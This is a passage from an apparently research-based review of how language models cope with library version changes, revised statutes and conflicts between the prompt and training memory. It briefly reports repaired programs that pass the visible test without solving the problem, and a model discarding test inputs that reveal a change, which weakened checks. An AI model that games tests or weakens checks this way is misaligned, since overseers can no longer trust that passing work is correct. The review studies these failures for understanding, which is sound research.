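| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 |

To rank the models, the researchers combine the stable score *S* and the evolving score *E* into a Software Evolution Understanding Score:

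score = 2*SE* / (*S* + *E*) − ½ × (standard deviation of *E* across versions) − ½ × (rate of answers from the wrong version)

For GPT-5.4, the first term is about 89.1 and the two penalties are 2.0 and 1.0, which leaves 86.1. The published figure is 86.0 because the researchers calculate the score separately for each library and task, then average the results. GPT-5.5 comes second with 85.1, mainly because its accuracy varies more between versions.

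### Why newer releases are harder

Accuracy on stable functions hardly depended on the release, but accuracy on evolving functions fell as releases got newer. On PyTorch, the gap between the two grew from 7.5 points for the oldest release to 24.8 for the newest for GPT-5.1, and from 5.6 to 11.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three of the models showed the same pattern on Django (websites), Transformers (language models) and aiohttp (network requests).

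An appendix to the paper largely rules out the training cutoff as the main cause of the decline. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have cutoffs in August 2025, and GPT-5.5 has one in December 2025. All three models' cutoffs are later than every release in the benchmark, yet their gaps still grow toward the newest releases. The cutoff does matter, but the decline begins well before it. For models whose cutoffs fall within the period covered, accuracy on evolving functions dropped by 4.8 points before the cutoff and by another 8.3 after it.

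Cipollone and colleagues attribute the decline to the amount of code that had accumulated for each version by the time of training. They didn't count that code, but they analyzed about 70,000 public dependency lists and found that projects often pin releases well behind the latest one, so a new release would take years to become common in public code. The pattern is hard to reconcile with the cutoff explanation, under which a model should best handle the last release before the cutoff.

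Competing versions explain only part of the decline, however. The evolving functions include new ones, which have no earlier form for a model to fall back on. Failing to name a new function is more like the drift in the Ukrainian court cases than like applying an old rule. New functions are probably also less well known than functions that have stayed the same through ten releases, so the stable functions are an imperfect control.

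### Wrong functions and wrong parameters

Classifying the errors gives more direct evidence. An *invalid* answer names a function that exists in the pinned release but isn't the right one. An *anachronistic* answer names a function that exists in another release but not in the pinned one. An *unknown* answer names a function that never appeared in any covered release, so the model probably invented it.

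When the models had to name a function, anachronistic answers were very rare. GPT-5.5 filled in 90.4% of the calls to evolving PyTorch functions correctly, while 5.1% of its answers were invalid, 3.7% were unknown and 0.4% were anachronistic. According to the paper, models fall back on common functions that exist in most versions. This is different from defaulting to an old version of a rule, and some of the resulting code may work well.

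Of the parameters that GPT-5.1 listed for PyTorch functions whose signatures had changed, 61.5% were correct, 12.2% belonged to another version and 26.3% did not exist in any version. GPT-5.5 got 87.1% right, with 6.3% from another version and 6.5% from none.

The anachronistic class includes both parameters that the maintainers had already removed and parameters they had not yet added, so it mixes old-rule and new-rule errors. GPT-5.1 gave anachronistic answers more often for newer releases. For the last release covered, an anachronistic parameter can only have come from an earlier release, so at least some of GPT-5.1's anachronistic answers are old-rule errors.

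### Naming the version

Adding the function's description raised accuracy in API calling by 10 to 20 points, but adding the version brought no measurable improvement. The researchers conclude that the models are largely "version-oblivious".

I think this conclusion goes further than the evidence on function names. The description can correct many errors because it specifies what the missing call should do, which the code alone often leaves open. Stating the version can correct only errors where the model picked a function from a different release, and these were probably rare. The parameter results support the conclusion better, because every signature recall prompt states the version and the models still mixed in parameters from other versions.

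The researchers repeated the PyTorch tests with reasoning enabled for three models. The table shows how many points the version added on evolving functions in these tests.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.1 | 1.7 |

Reasoning raised scores overall, but GPT-5.1's gap between stable and evolving functions still grew from 5.2 points on the oldest release to 21.7 on the newest. Reasoning with a hint helped much more in the Chinese court cases, where the models already knew the legal rules, but reasoning can't recover a function parameter that a model never learned properly.

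A model could look the parameter up instead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a web search tool for 16,444 of the questions, all of which included the version, but never used it. The instructions may have discouraged searching, since they called for only the missing code. But the result fits the researchers' concern that a model won't search for a change it doesn't know about.

### Which release a model picks

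Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, studied which library versions models choose when they aren't told which to use. They gave ten models 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow and asked for a version number next to each library.

The models converged on a few releases. For `requests`, a library for fetching web pages that has more than 50 releases, 75% of the version numbers were 2.31.0. For NumPy, 43% were 1.24.3. The median release date of each model's choices was 9 to 31 months before that model's training cutoff. For GPT-5.4, the lag was about 16 months. Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 397B both came out in early 2026, but their median choices dated from July and June 2023. The exact lags are uncertain because the researchers had to ask some models, including these two, for their own cutoffs, which is unreliable, but this doesn't affect the release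 dates.

Like LLaMA2's undated answers, these choices are newer than they would be if the models preferred the oldest version, but older than if they preferred the version that was current at the training cutoff. A preference for the version that appears most often in the training data fits better, because a release that has been popular for a year or two appears in far more code and documentation than one released a month before the cutoff.

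An older release isn't necessarily a bad choice, since developers often pin older releases themselves. About three quarters of the questions date from 2020 to 2022, which may also have led the models to choose older versions.

However, old releases can have security flaws. Depending on the model, 36.7% to 55.7% of the tasks involved at least one library version with a publicly known vulnerability. Between 72% and 91% of the vulnerabilities, again depending on the model, had become public before the model's training cutoff, so information about them could have been in its training data.

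The reported share of affected tasks is probably too high because the researchers used only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability and, when a model gave no version, counted the latest release as of February 2026 instead. The most common vulnerable version, Django 6.0.1, appeared 400 times. It came out after almost all of the models' cutoffs, so most of those cases are probably substitutions. GPT-5.4's figure of 46.2% is more reliable because the model gave a version for 95% of the libraries it used.

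The format of the request also mattered. When the researchers asked for a separate file listing the required libraries, GPT-5.4 gave versions for only 6.5% of them. When no version is given, installation software normally installs the latest release, which avoids outdated versions but may break code written for an earlier one.

Many of the chosen versions didn't install. Python 3.12 dropped a component called distutils that many older libraries need. In a second set of tasks, 90.8% of DeepSeek V3.2's solutions passed an installation and compatibility check under Python 3.10, but only 34.2% did under Python 3.12. About 11% of all the version numbers didn't match any published release. Anyone who tries to install the libraries will at least notice these failures immediately.

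### What running the code corrects

Coding agents can run their code, read the error messages and try again. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps with version errors, using 328 Python problems based on documented changes in 26 libraries. Each problem specifies a library version, and hidden tests run the answer with that version installed.

One problem asks for a violin plot using version 0.13.0 of the plotting library seaborn. GPT-4o-mini's code set the smoothing with the `bw` parameter and failed the test. That version had deprecated `bw` in favor of `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

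The best models solved 48% to 51% of the problems on the first attempt, with OpenAI's o1 highest at 51.2%. Most of the library versions dated from 2021 to 2023, so they should have been in the models' training data. Problems that involved new features were the hardest, which fits the LibEvoBench results. Some failures may have come from ordinary programming mistakes rather than from using the wrong version.

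These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would very likely do better. On LibEvoBench, the score for evolving functions rose from 71.7 for GPT-4.1 to 86.1 for GPT-5.5.

For each problem the model failed, the researchers then showed it the error from a simpler, visible test and let it try again. The table gives the percentage of problems solved before and after the retry.

| Model | Hidden tests, first attempt | Hidden tests, after retry | Visible test, first attempt | Visible test, after retry |
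|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8 | 65.9 | 55.8 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5 | 63.4 | 49.1 | 76.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.2 | 70.4 | 50.6 | 79.0 |

Error messages clearly help, but part of the improvement is specific to the test that produced them. After repair, the gap between visible and hidden test scores widened for every model. GPT-4.1's two scores were almost equal at first, but its visible score ended up 13.4 points higher. Some of the repaired programs evidently passed the visible test without fully solving the problem.

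Access to tools doesn't guarantee this improvement. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could run commands and search the internet, but with Claude 3.7 Sonnet it solved 48.8% of the problems, the same share as the model alone. In a separate experiment with a simpler agent, being able to run code raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 41.7% to 55.3% when it searched with DuckDuckGo. GPT-4o's score rose from 25.4% to 50.0% with a different search tool, but Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell slightly in one of its three configurations.

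An agent can also struggle to move code to an older release even when it handles a newer one well. In *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions* (2026), 16 models repaired between 19% and 59% of the failures caused by version changes in software for programming quantum computers. Several strong models fixed every failure when the target was version 2.0, while several models fixed almost none when it was the earlier version 1.3.

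In the same benchmark, weaker models mostly failed with import errors, which stop a program, while stronger models more often triggered deprecation warnings, which usually let it continue. The stronger models' errors can therefore be harder to notice, because a test that checks only the output will pass the code until a later release removes the deprecated function.

### Errors that pass the tests

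Some changes produce neither an error nor a warning. For example, Python's `sum()` became more accurate in version 3.12, so `sum([0.1] * 10)` used to return 0.9999999999999999 and now returns 1.0. If a program compares new totals with ones saved under an older version, they may no longer match. A test that sums 0.5 and 0.25 would miss the change because both versions return the same result.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, examined how often checks miss such problems. They built 73 tasks around documented changes in Python, Node.js (which runs JavaScript programs) and the database software SQLite. In each task, a program must still meet the same requirement after an upgrade. The researchers assembled every possible repair from a fixed set of code fragments and ran each one. A check that used only typical inputs approved 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one unusual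 input, chosen with the help of the release note, reduced this to 6.5%.

These percentages cover all the wrong repairs offered as options, including many that no model would choose. In another experiment, models wrote complete programs themselves. The table shows how many of their wrong programs passed the check, counting only those that ran without errors.

| Model | Typical inputs only | With the unusual input |
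|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.7% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3.6 | 65.3% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.3% | 48.1% |

GPT-5.6 Luna wrote few wrong programs, but they were much harder to catch. Having an agent write its own tests only partly solves this problem. When the models wrote test inputs before choosing a repair from a menu, they released fewer wrong repairs, but the reductions weren't statistically significant. The choice of test input matters most, and choosing a good one requires knowing what changed.

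Even a perfect test of a program's output can't reveal a vulnerable library. Wang, Wu and colleagues describe a model that chose version 41.0.3 of `cryptography`, an encryption library. That version installs without trouble but has seven known vulnerabilities. To detect them, a developer or agent has to check the version against a vulnerability database.

Asking the models to avoid vulnerable library versions made little difference. The share of tasks affected by such versions fell from 46.2% to 44.0% for GPT-5.4 and rose from 50.5% to 54.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the researchers looked up the safest available version of each library and put it in the prompt, the shares fell to 10.9% and 15.0%. Some affected tasks remained because some libraries had no release without known vulnerabilities, and because the models added libraries that weren't listed in the prompt.

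## New software documentation placed in the prompt

A model can easily copy a safe version number from its prompt. But when a release changes how a function works, the model has to read about the change and write code that may contradict thousands of examples from its training.

Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, tested how well models use new documentation placed in the prompt. They collected 270 changes to eight Python libraries from releases after December 2023, and chose 11 models whose training data ended before then. Of the changes, 45 deprecated or removed a function that had a recommended replacement, 128 modified a function (for example, by changing its parameters), and 97 added a new one. For each change, a model had to write a short program that used the updated function. The prompt contained a brief note about the change, either alone or with the function's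 full documentation. One note says that SciPy has removed `scipy.histogram` and that programmers should use `numpy.histogram` instead.

The results use two measures:

adoption rate = programs that use the update at least partly / all programs

executable rate = programs that use the update at least partly and run / programs that use the update at least partly

GPT-5 mini classified each program by whether it used the update, and its labels matched human labels on 91.4% of a sample of 1,000. The researchers then ran the programs that passed this check, each with the library release that introduced the update.

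| Prompt | Adoption rate | Executable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Note only | 74.6% | 42.6% |
| Note and full documentation | 92.9% | 66.4% |
| Note, documentation, reasoning and self-check | about 95% | about 74% |

With the note alone, about a third of all programs both used the update and ran. Full documentation raised this to about three in five. In LibEvoBench, too, a description of the missing function helped much more than a version number. But on modified functions, GPT-4o mini's executable rate fell from 77.7% to 70.2% with documentation, and CodeLlama-13B's fell from 41.9% to 14.3%.

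For the last row of the table, the prompt included instructions to analyze the documentation before writing the program and to check the code afterward. The model had to confirm that the old function was gone, that the new call had all its required parameters and no invented ones, and that the code was valid. If any check failed, it had to rewrite the program. Most of the improvement came from the self-check, even though the models could only reread their code, not run it.

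### How many failures were old-rule errors

Even with the most helpful prompt, 195 of the 2,970 programs didn't use the update, and another 781 used it but didn't run. Of those 195, 16.4% used only the old function and 12.3% mixed old and new usage. Together, these make up about 56 clear cases of old usage, or 6% of the 976 failures.

The true number is probably higher. The largest group among the 195, at 42.1%, left out what the update required. Most of these programs called a modified function by its correct name but ignored the change to its parameters. The model may well have written these calls as it had learned them. Of the 781 programs that failed to run, 26.6% failed because of wrong parameters, some of which may come from earlier releases. But even if every case in both groups were an old-rule error, the total would be only about 35% of the failures.

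Many of the other errors had nothing to do with an earlier rule. When asked to use NumPy's new `unique_values` function, GPT-4o mini called the older `unique` function and named a variable `unique_values`. The code didn't follow the instructions, but it broke no rule because both functions exist in the new release. In another case, the same model misspelled the name of SciPy's "genz-malik" integration method as "genz-malek".

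Nearly half of the 781 programs failed for reasons unrelated to the update, such as syntax errors. The models were small or dated: CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder, small versions of DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-4o mini. Ashik and colleagues needed models with early training cutoffs, so they couldn't use current ones. They also didn't test the models on unchanged functions with the same kind of documentation, which would have shown how much of the failure came from the models' weak programming ability.

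A current model would surely write fewer broken programs, but it might still apply only part of an update. The closest evidence comes from the medical guidelines, where GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes recognized a revision but did not fully incorporate it.

### When the prompt contradicts the training data

Unlike a new function, a modified function has an earlier version for the model to remember, so its documentation creates a context-memory conflict. The same conflict arises when the prompt gives a tenant's required notice period as two months and the training data gives it as one. The model can follow the prompt, follow its memory or mix the two, and researchers have reached very different conclusions about which it tends to do.

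In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) argue that how a model responds to a passage that contradicts its beliefs depends largely on the task. They identified the beliefs of six models by asking each the same question in several wordings and keeping only consistent answers. They then gave the model a passage that agreed with its belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. If a model believed that a boulder had carved the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, the plausible alternative was Mars's gravity and the absurd one was a dance party.

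A conflict between the passage and the model's belief made little difference when the model only had to copy a sentence from the passage. When models had to answer from the passage alone, all of them did worse if it contradicted their beliefs. GPT-5.2 had the largest gap, scoring about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with ones that agreed with it. Models didn't reliably follow the opposite instruction, to use only their own knowledge, either. Under that instruction, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with it, 71.8% when the passage was absurd and 33.7% when it was plausible but contradictory. GPT-5.2 therefore relied too much on its memory when told to use the passage and too little when told to use its own knowledge.

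The models tested in Jeripity Venkata's *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) followed the prompt much more often. The study used 450 questions, mostly about films, books and similar works, and put a false answer in the prompt, such as the wrong director of a film. The table shows how often each model gave that false answer. The last two columns come from a subset of 100 questions.

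| Model | False answer in prompt | Model had already answered | Told to use only the document | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |

The instruction had the largest effect. Most models also followed the document less often after giving their own answer. So a user who asks about the notice period, gets the old answer and then pastes in the new statute may be less likely to get the updated answer than one who starts with the statute.

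The two studies disagree about whether a model told to use only the document will do so. Part of the reason may be that GPT-5.2's 31-point gap comes from absurd passages, and real revisions are seldom absurd. The studies also differed in how well the models knew the answers. Sun and colleagues kept only questions on which a model had a stable belief, whereas without a document GPT-5.5 answered only 62% of Jeripity Venkata's questions correctly, and DeepSeek V3 only 40%. A model that knows little about a film is probably less likely to reject a document that names the wrong director.

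The wording of a question can also affect whether a model answers from the prompt or from memory. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and asked for the capital. Changing only the wording of the final question shifted how often a model answered from memory by as much as 95 percentage points. For Qwen3-14B, the shift came from replacing a plain question with an unfinished sentence that began "Of course, the capital of". A result from one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will respond to different wording.

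All 31 models followed a false claim more often when a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborated on it than when a single sentence stated it. This may partly explain why Ashik and colleagues found that full documentation worked better than a note, although documentation also supplies details a model needs to write working code.

### Well-known facts and facts that keep changing

If models are more likely to give the old answer despite the prompt when their training data contains more text on that answer, this favors attestation over the other two explanations.

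Jeripity Venkata distinguishes the *strength* of a memory (how often the fact appeared in training) from its *consistency* (whether the training data gave one version or several). The study estimated strength from Wikipedia page views and consistency from the number of edits to the subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Strength predicted resistance to the false answer, but consistency had no measurable effect. When GPT-5.5 had already given its own answer, it switched to the false one on 94.6% of questions about obscure subjects and 71.0% of those about famous ones.

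*DYNAMICQA* points the other way. Its researchers took facts that had changed on Wikidata and facts that had not, and gave three small models Wikipedia passages in which they had swapped the answer for a similar one. They measured the effect by sampling answers with and without the passage, sorting each set into groups with the same meaning, and comparing every group from one set with every group from the other:

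persuasion score = (1 / *RU*) Σ Σ KL(*p*ᵣ, *p*ᵤ)

*R* is the number of groups without the passage, and *U* is the number with it. *p*ᵣ and *p*ᵤ are the word probabilities for one group of each kind, and KL is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. A higher score means the passage changed the model's answers more.

In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2025) reports that passages about facts that never change influenced the models' answers most, and passages about facts that change often influenced them least. Augenstein calls the number of changes the strongest and most consistent predictor of low influence, ahead of the fact's popularity. This is a problem for anyone who relies on retrieval, because facts that change often most need updating.

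The studies probably disagree largely because they counted changes differently. *DYNAMICQA* counted edits to the particular fact in question. Jeripity Venkata counted every edit to the subject's entry, so a question about a politician's father could get a high count because of edits about elections. The questions in that study were also mostly about things that don't change, such as who wrote a book. Jeripity Venkata acknowledged both limits and suggested that consistency may matter more for facts that do change. *DYNAMICQA* is the better guide to revised rules in this respect, although its models are much older and smaller.

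The persuasion score is limited because it measures how much a model's answers change rather than what the final answers are. A model that already gave the passage's answer half the time would score about half as high as one that had never given it, even if both gave it every time with the passage in the prompt. The swapped answers were also false, whereas a real revision may already appear in the training data, which could make it easier for a model to accept.

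The effect of memory strength is consistent with an explanation based on how often a fact appears in training text, but not every model shows it. Fouilhé and colleagues found that 17 of 31 models relied more on memory for often-mentioned countries, but they found no such effect in Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B. They suggest that models trained on enough text may remember even rare facts firmly. None of these studies compared older and newer versions of a fact that had equal amounts of training text, so they can't rule out a separate effect of age.

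All of these studies also used artificial conflicts. Augenstein reports that when her group tested models on claims and real web documents, the models rejected the documents less often than synthetic tests suggest. Direct conflicts were rare in the retrieved documents.

### A correction next to the outdated text

Companies often keep an old document in the prompt and add a correction. The conflict is then within the prompt, and the model can follow the old version even if it never saw that version in training.

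*What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (Shepard, 2026) tests this on Llama-3.1-8B, mostly with questions that require combining two facts. Suppose a text says that Ana leads a project and works in Oslo, and a correction says that she now works in Lima. To correctly answer where the project's leader works, the model has to connect the correction to a question that doesn't mention Ana.

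The actual texts were about 6,000 tokens long and described invented people, projects and places. Shepard kept only questions that the model got right from a corrected text and wrong from the outdated one, so any failure meant it hadn't used the correction properly. With the outdated text and a single correction in the prompt, the model answered about 34% of the questions correctly. When the correction was mixed in with 511 updates about other facts, it answered 9% correctly. Sorting the updates so that the newest came first didn't help, but retrieving only the most relevant ones raised the score to 23.5%. Adding text that revised nothing lowered the score much less than adding the same amount of other revisions.

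The wording of the correction made an enormous difference. The table shows results for a single correction.

| Form of the correction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| New value with a label, but no mention of the question | 10.6% |
| Ordinary sentence in the style of the text | about 34% |
| Revised fact alone | 44.4% |
| Question and verified answer in a fixed template | 92.4% |
| Ordinary prose that names the question | 92.9% |

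Because the template states the question and the answer together, the model doesn't have to combine two facts. But when Shepard put a wrong value in the template, the model gave that value 87.7% of the time, so a developer who writes corrections this way has to control who can add them. The developer also has to predict what users will ask, which is feasible for a refund period but difficult for a long policy with many exceptions.

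These rates come from one small model. A brief check on Qwen3-8B found the same effect of naming the question, with higher scores overall. Questions that needed only one fact were easier for Llama too. A stronger model would probably connect the facts more often, but the simplest remedy is to replace the outdated passage, which removes the conflict regardless of the model.

Outdated text can also enter the prompt unnoticed. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a large software project built with coding agents. At least twice, old project documents led the agents to write code that conflicted with recent changes. The project now has a program that warns the agent when someone has changed the code without updating the matching document. An agent's own past work can have a similar effect. *Experience Rot* (2026) reports that agents whose earlier tasks used an outdated interface can fail where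 agents without that experience succeed, even when they have complete documentation for the new version.

### Release notes and silent changes

Documentation is most useful when a change produces no error message, as with Python's `sum()`. In their study of repairs after upgrades, Chen and colleagues put excerpts from the release notes in the prompt for every repair, and also ran one test without them. The table shows how many of the 66 affected tasks each model repaired correctly by choosing from a menu of code fragments. Seven tasks had no correct repair on the menu, and choosing at random would repair about 16 correctly.

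| Model | Without release notes | With release notes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 53 | 52 |
| Qwen3.6 | 46 | 45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 41 | 40 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27 | 33 |

Only the weakest model seemed to benefit from the release notes. Release notes may still be useful, because the menu and the stated requirement often revealed the answer, and the models may already have known many of the changes. But the result does show that missing information wasn't the main cause of the remaining errors. When the models wrote whole programs with the notes in the prompt, some programs were wrong but passed a check on typical inputs. This happened in 8.2% of attempts for GPT-5.6 Luna, the lowest rate, and 22.6% for Qwen3.6, the highest.

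The models also misjudged what the notes implied. In a separate step, GPT-5.6 Luna read the notes, wrote test inputs to catch faulty repairs, and judged whether the program's old output was still correct for each input. The requirement hadn't changed in these tasks, only the underlying software. Yet the model marked 35 of its 176 inputs as cases where the old output no longer applied, and a disproportionate number of those were inputs that revealed the change. Discarding those 35 inputs raised the share of wrong candidate repairs that passed the check from 7.0% to 15.7% and didn't prevent any correct repair from being rejected. This resembles a new-rule error, since the model treated a change in Python as a change in what the program was supposed to do.

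Models were also unreliable at stating the correct output themselves. Their own tests rejected 65% of the correct programs written by gpt-oss-20b, 49% of those by Qwen3.6 and 13% of those by GPT-5.6 Luna, because the expected results in those tests were wrong. Chen and colleagues recommend running the old program on the old version of the software and using its output as the standard. This works when an upgrade is supposed to leave the results unchanged, but if the rule itself has changed, someone has to work out the new answers independently.

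## Rules stated in the prompt that contradict the usual ones

Release notes did little to help the stronger models in the repair experiment, which suggests that knowing about a change and applying it are separate difficulties. Experiments with unusual rules test only whether a model can apply a rule. The researchers write the rule into the prompt and ask for a decision that depends on it, so a wrong decision can't be due to the model not having the rule.

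Even when the prompt states a rule, the model may have had little practice applying it. Or a more common rule may *interfere*, so that the model reads the stated rule but decides the case at least partly by the usual one. Interference is a context-memory conflict that occurs when a model has to apply a rule rather than repeat a fact. A newly revised rule can cause both problems. For example, a two-month notice period is less familiar than the one-month period it replaced and also contradicts it.

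### Unfamiliar positions under ordinary chess rules

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, found that models do worse on unfamiliar positions even when the rules are unchanged. They asked five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, for the best move in 1,500 positions. A third of the positions had occurred at least 1,000 times each in a database of master games. Another third came from ten random moves by each side and did not appear in the database. For the rest, a program scattered the kings and up to ten other pieces per side across the board.

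The models played worse as the positions became less familiar. On the scattered positions, models with little or no reasoning did about as badly as a program that picks legal moves at random. Scattered positions may offer more ways to blunder, so Pleiss and colleagues treat illegal moves as stronger evidence. The rules for legal moves are the same in every position, but every model proposed illegal moves at a sharply higher rate in the unfamiliar ones.

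No competing rule was involved here. So when a model does badly under an unusual rule, unfamiliarity is the obvious explanation, and a study that claims interference from the usual rule needs a control that excludes unfamiliarity.

### Majority, minority and invented rules in US law

American states often have different rules for the same legal question, and Doyle and Tucker (2026) used these differences as a natural experiment in *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember*. They studied damages, hearsay (statements made out of court and offered as evidence) and non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining competitors. In each area, they compared a rule that most states follow, a rule that few follow and a hypothetical rule that no state has adopted. They used the number of states following each rule as a proxy for how much training text reflects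 it.

In every prompt, Doyle and Tucker told the model to act as a legal expert answering an exam question, then gave it one of the rules and a set of facts. They wrote 8 to 12 sets of facts for each area so that each rule changes the outcome.

Suppose a contract bars a sales manager from working for competitors for four years, and the longest reasonable period is one year. In most states, a court can shorten the ban to one year. Wisconsin voids the whole clause, so the manager can join a competitor immediately. A hypothetical rule might cut every excessive ban to half its length, which would leave two years. The facts are the same in each case, and someone who can follow one of these rules should be able to follow the others.

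Doyle and Tucker found that models did best on majority rules and worst on minority rules, with hypothetical rules in between. Unfamiliarity alone would not produce this order, because the hypothetical rules are the least familiar.

| Explanation | Expected order, best to worst |
|---|---|
| The model applies whatever rule it is given | All equal |
| Unfamiliar rules are harder | Majority, minority, hypothetical |
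| The majority rule interferes equally with any rule that contradicts it | Majority, then minority and hypothetical level |
| The majority rule interferes more with the minority rule | Majority, hypothetical, minority |

Only the last row matches the result, and it needs an extra assumption, since the hypothetical rule contradicts the majority rule too. One plausible reason for the difference is that legal writing rarely mentions a minority rule without also describing the majority one. A textbook passage on Wisconsin's approach, for example, will probably add that most states trim the clause instead. Stating the minority rule in a prompt would then also cue the majority rule, whereas an invented rule has no such association in the training data.

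The study's hypothetical rules address the objection that unusual rules are simply harder, but only if they were otherwise as difficult as the minority rules. A rule that researchers invent for an exam question may well be cleaner than one that courts have developed over a century, and models have presumably read many law exams with invented rules. The study also uses few fact patterns. Each one accounts for 8 to 12.5 percentage points within an area and about three or four points across all areas combined, so a modest gap between minority and hypothetical rules could come from a handful of questions.

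The wrong answers would be more informative than the order of the scores. A model that has Wisconsin's rule in its prompt but answers "one year" has applied the majority rule, while one that answers "three years" has made some other mistake.

If the interference is real, it favors attestation over the other two explanations for a model's default. Majority and minority rules are both in force, each in its own states, so the law at the training cutoff gives no reason to prefer either. The majority rule is also not always the older one, but it is consistently the one that more states have and, presumably, more text uses.

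Interference can come from a familiar method as well as from a memorized answer. In *Beyond Memorization*, Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) argue that the distinction between memorization and reasoning is too coarse for newer models, which often match a task to a familiar template and apply its solution. Their argument concerns logic puzzles in which people reason about what others know, but it also fits the sales manager example. A model could recognize an overlong non-compete clause, follow the usual steps for trimming it and fail to apply the sentence in the prompt that forbids trimming.

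Doyle and Tucker warn that benchmarks built from common legal materials probably overstate models' legal reasoning, because the familiar rule also gives the right answer. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in tax law, where contamination (test material that was already in the training data) can inflate results. They also compare models working alone with hybrid systems, in which a model translates the statute into a formal language and a separate program draws the conclusions. The program applies only the rules it is given, so interference from the majority rule could enter only through the translation.

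### Criminal statutes with altered articles

An amendment usually changes only part of a rule. *LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by altering articles of criminal law and checking whether models that predict court judgments changed their predictions to match. It divided each article into six components. The table applies this division, with illustrative amendments, to a simplified article: "An official who intentionally discloses a state secret shall, if the circumstances are serious, be imprisoned for up to three years."

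| Component | In the article | A possible amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | An official | Anyone |
| Action | Discloses | Discloses or copies |
| Object | A state secret | A secret of the highest class |
| Objective condition | If the circumstances are serious | Deleted |
| Subjective condition | Intentionally | Intentionally or negligently |
| Term of sentence | Up to three years | Three to seven years |

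An amendment can widen or narrow the article's scope, add or remove a condition, or change the punishment. Han and colleagues combined these operations with the components to get 31 types of revision. For each type, the published *LawShift* dataset has the law before and after the revision, with matching cases.

No court has ruled under these invented articles, so there are no judgments to serve as an answer key. Han and colleagues therefore used *metamorphic testing*, a software engineering method in which the tester checks outputs by working out how they should change when the input changes.

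Take the amendment from "an official" to "anyone". The steps would be:

1. Start with a case in which an official disclosed a secret and the article applies.
2. Edit the facts so that the person is a private contractor. Under the original article, the case should now fall outside the offense.
3. Replace the article with the amended one. The contractor's case should now fall inside the offense.
4. Run the official's case under the amended article too. That result should stay the same.

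The wording of the amendment determines all of these expectations without a judge. A change in the prison sentence works similarly. If the term rises from "up to three years" to "three to seven years", a prediction of two years for the official must go up, although nobody can say exactly by how much.

A model passes a test if it produces the expected result, and the *pass rate* is the share of tests it passes. A model that ignored every amendment would pass the tests where the outcome should stay the same and fail the tests where it should change. With equal numbers of each kind, its overall pass rate would be 50%, which could look like partial success.

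The five models, which ranged from neural networks designed for judgment prediction to large language models, came close to this pattern. Han and colleagues report that all five were reliable where the prediction should not change and struggled badly where it should. Large language models adapted better than the others only when the amendment changed the sentence for an offense, not when it changed the conditions for an offense or who or what the article covered.

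Changes to the penalty may be easier for the model because it can take the new range more or less directly from the article. When the article changes who can commit the offense from "an official" to "anyone", the model has to reconsider the facts to decide whether the offense covers the contractor.

Every model also did better when an amendment stated a revision explicitly than when it implied the revision by rephrasing. For the secrets article, an explicit expansion might add "or a contractor" after "an official", while an implicit one might replace "an official" with "a person entrusted with the secret". Both cover the contractor, but only the explicit version contains the word that appears in the facts. Han and colleagues reasonably suspect that the models rely on matching keywords.

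The tests where the result should not change serve as a control. If altered articles were just harder to understand, the models would probably make more mistakes on the official's case too. But these tests don't show why the models left the contractor's result unchanged. Memory of the old article may have interfered, or the models may have predicted the result from the facts and made little use of any article. The second explanation is especially likely for the specialized networks, which learn from past cases decided under the original law. *LawShift* is good evidence that models fail to update their predictions to reflect an amendment, but weaker evidence that memory of the old rule is the cause.

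### Atomic chess

In chess, researchers can change a rule while keeping the facts fixed, and score any decision with a strong chess program. *Atomic chess* uses the same board, pieces and notation as ordinary chess, but every capture causes an explosion that removes the capturing piece, the captured piece and everything on the surrounding squares except pawns. A player wins by blowing up the opponent's king.

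Suppose White's queen can take an undefended knight that stands next to a White rook. In ordinary chess this wins a knight for nothing, but in atomic chess White also loses the queen and the rook, because a capture removes the capturing piece and every adjacent piece except pawns.

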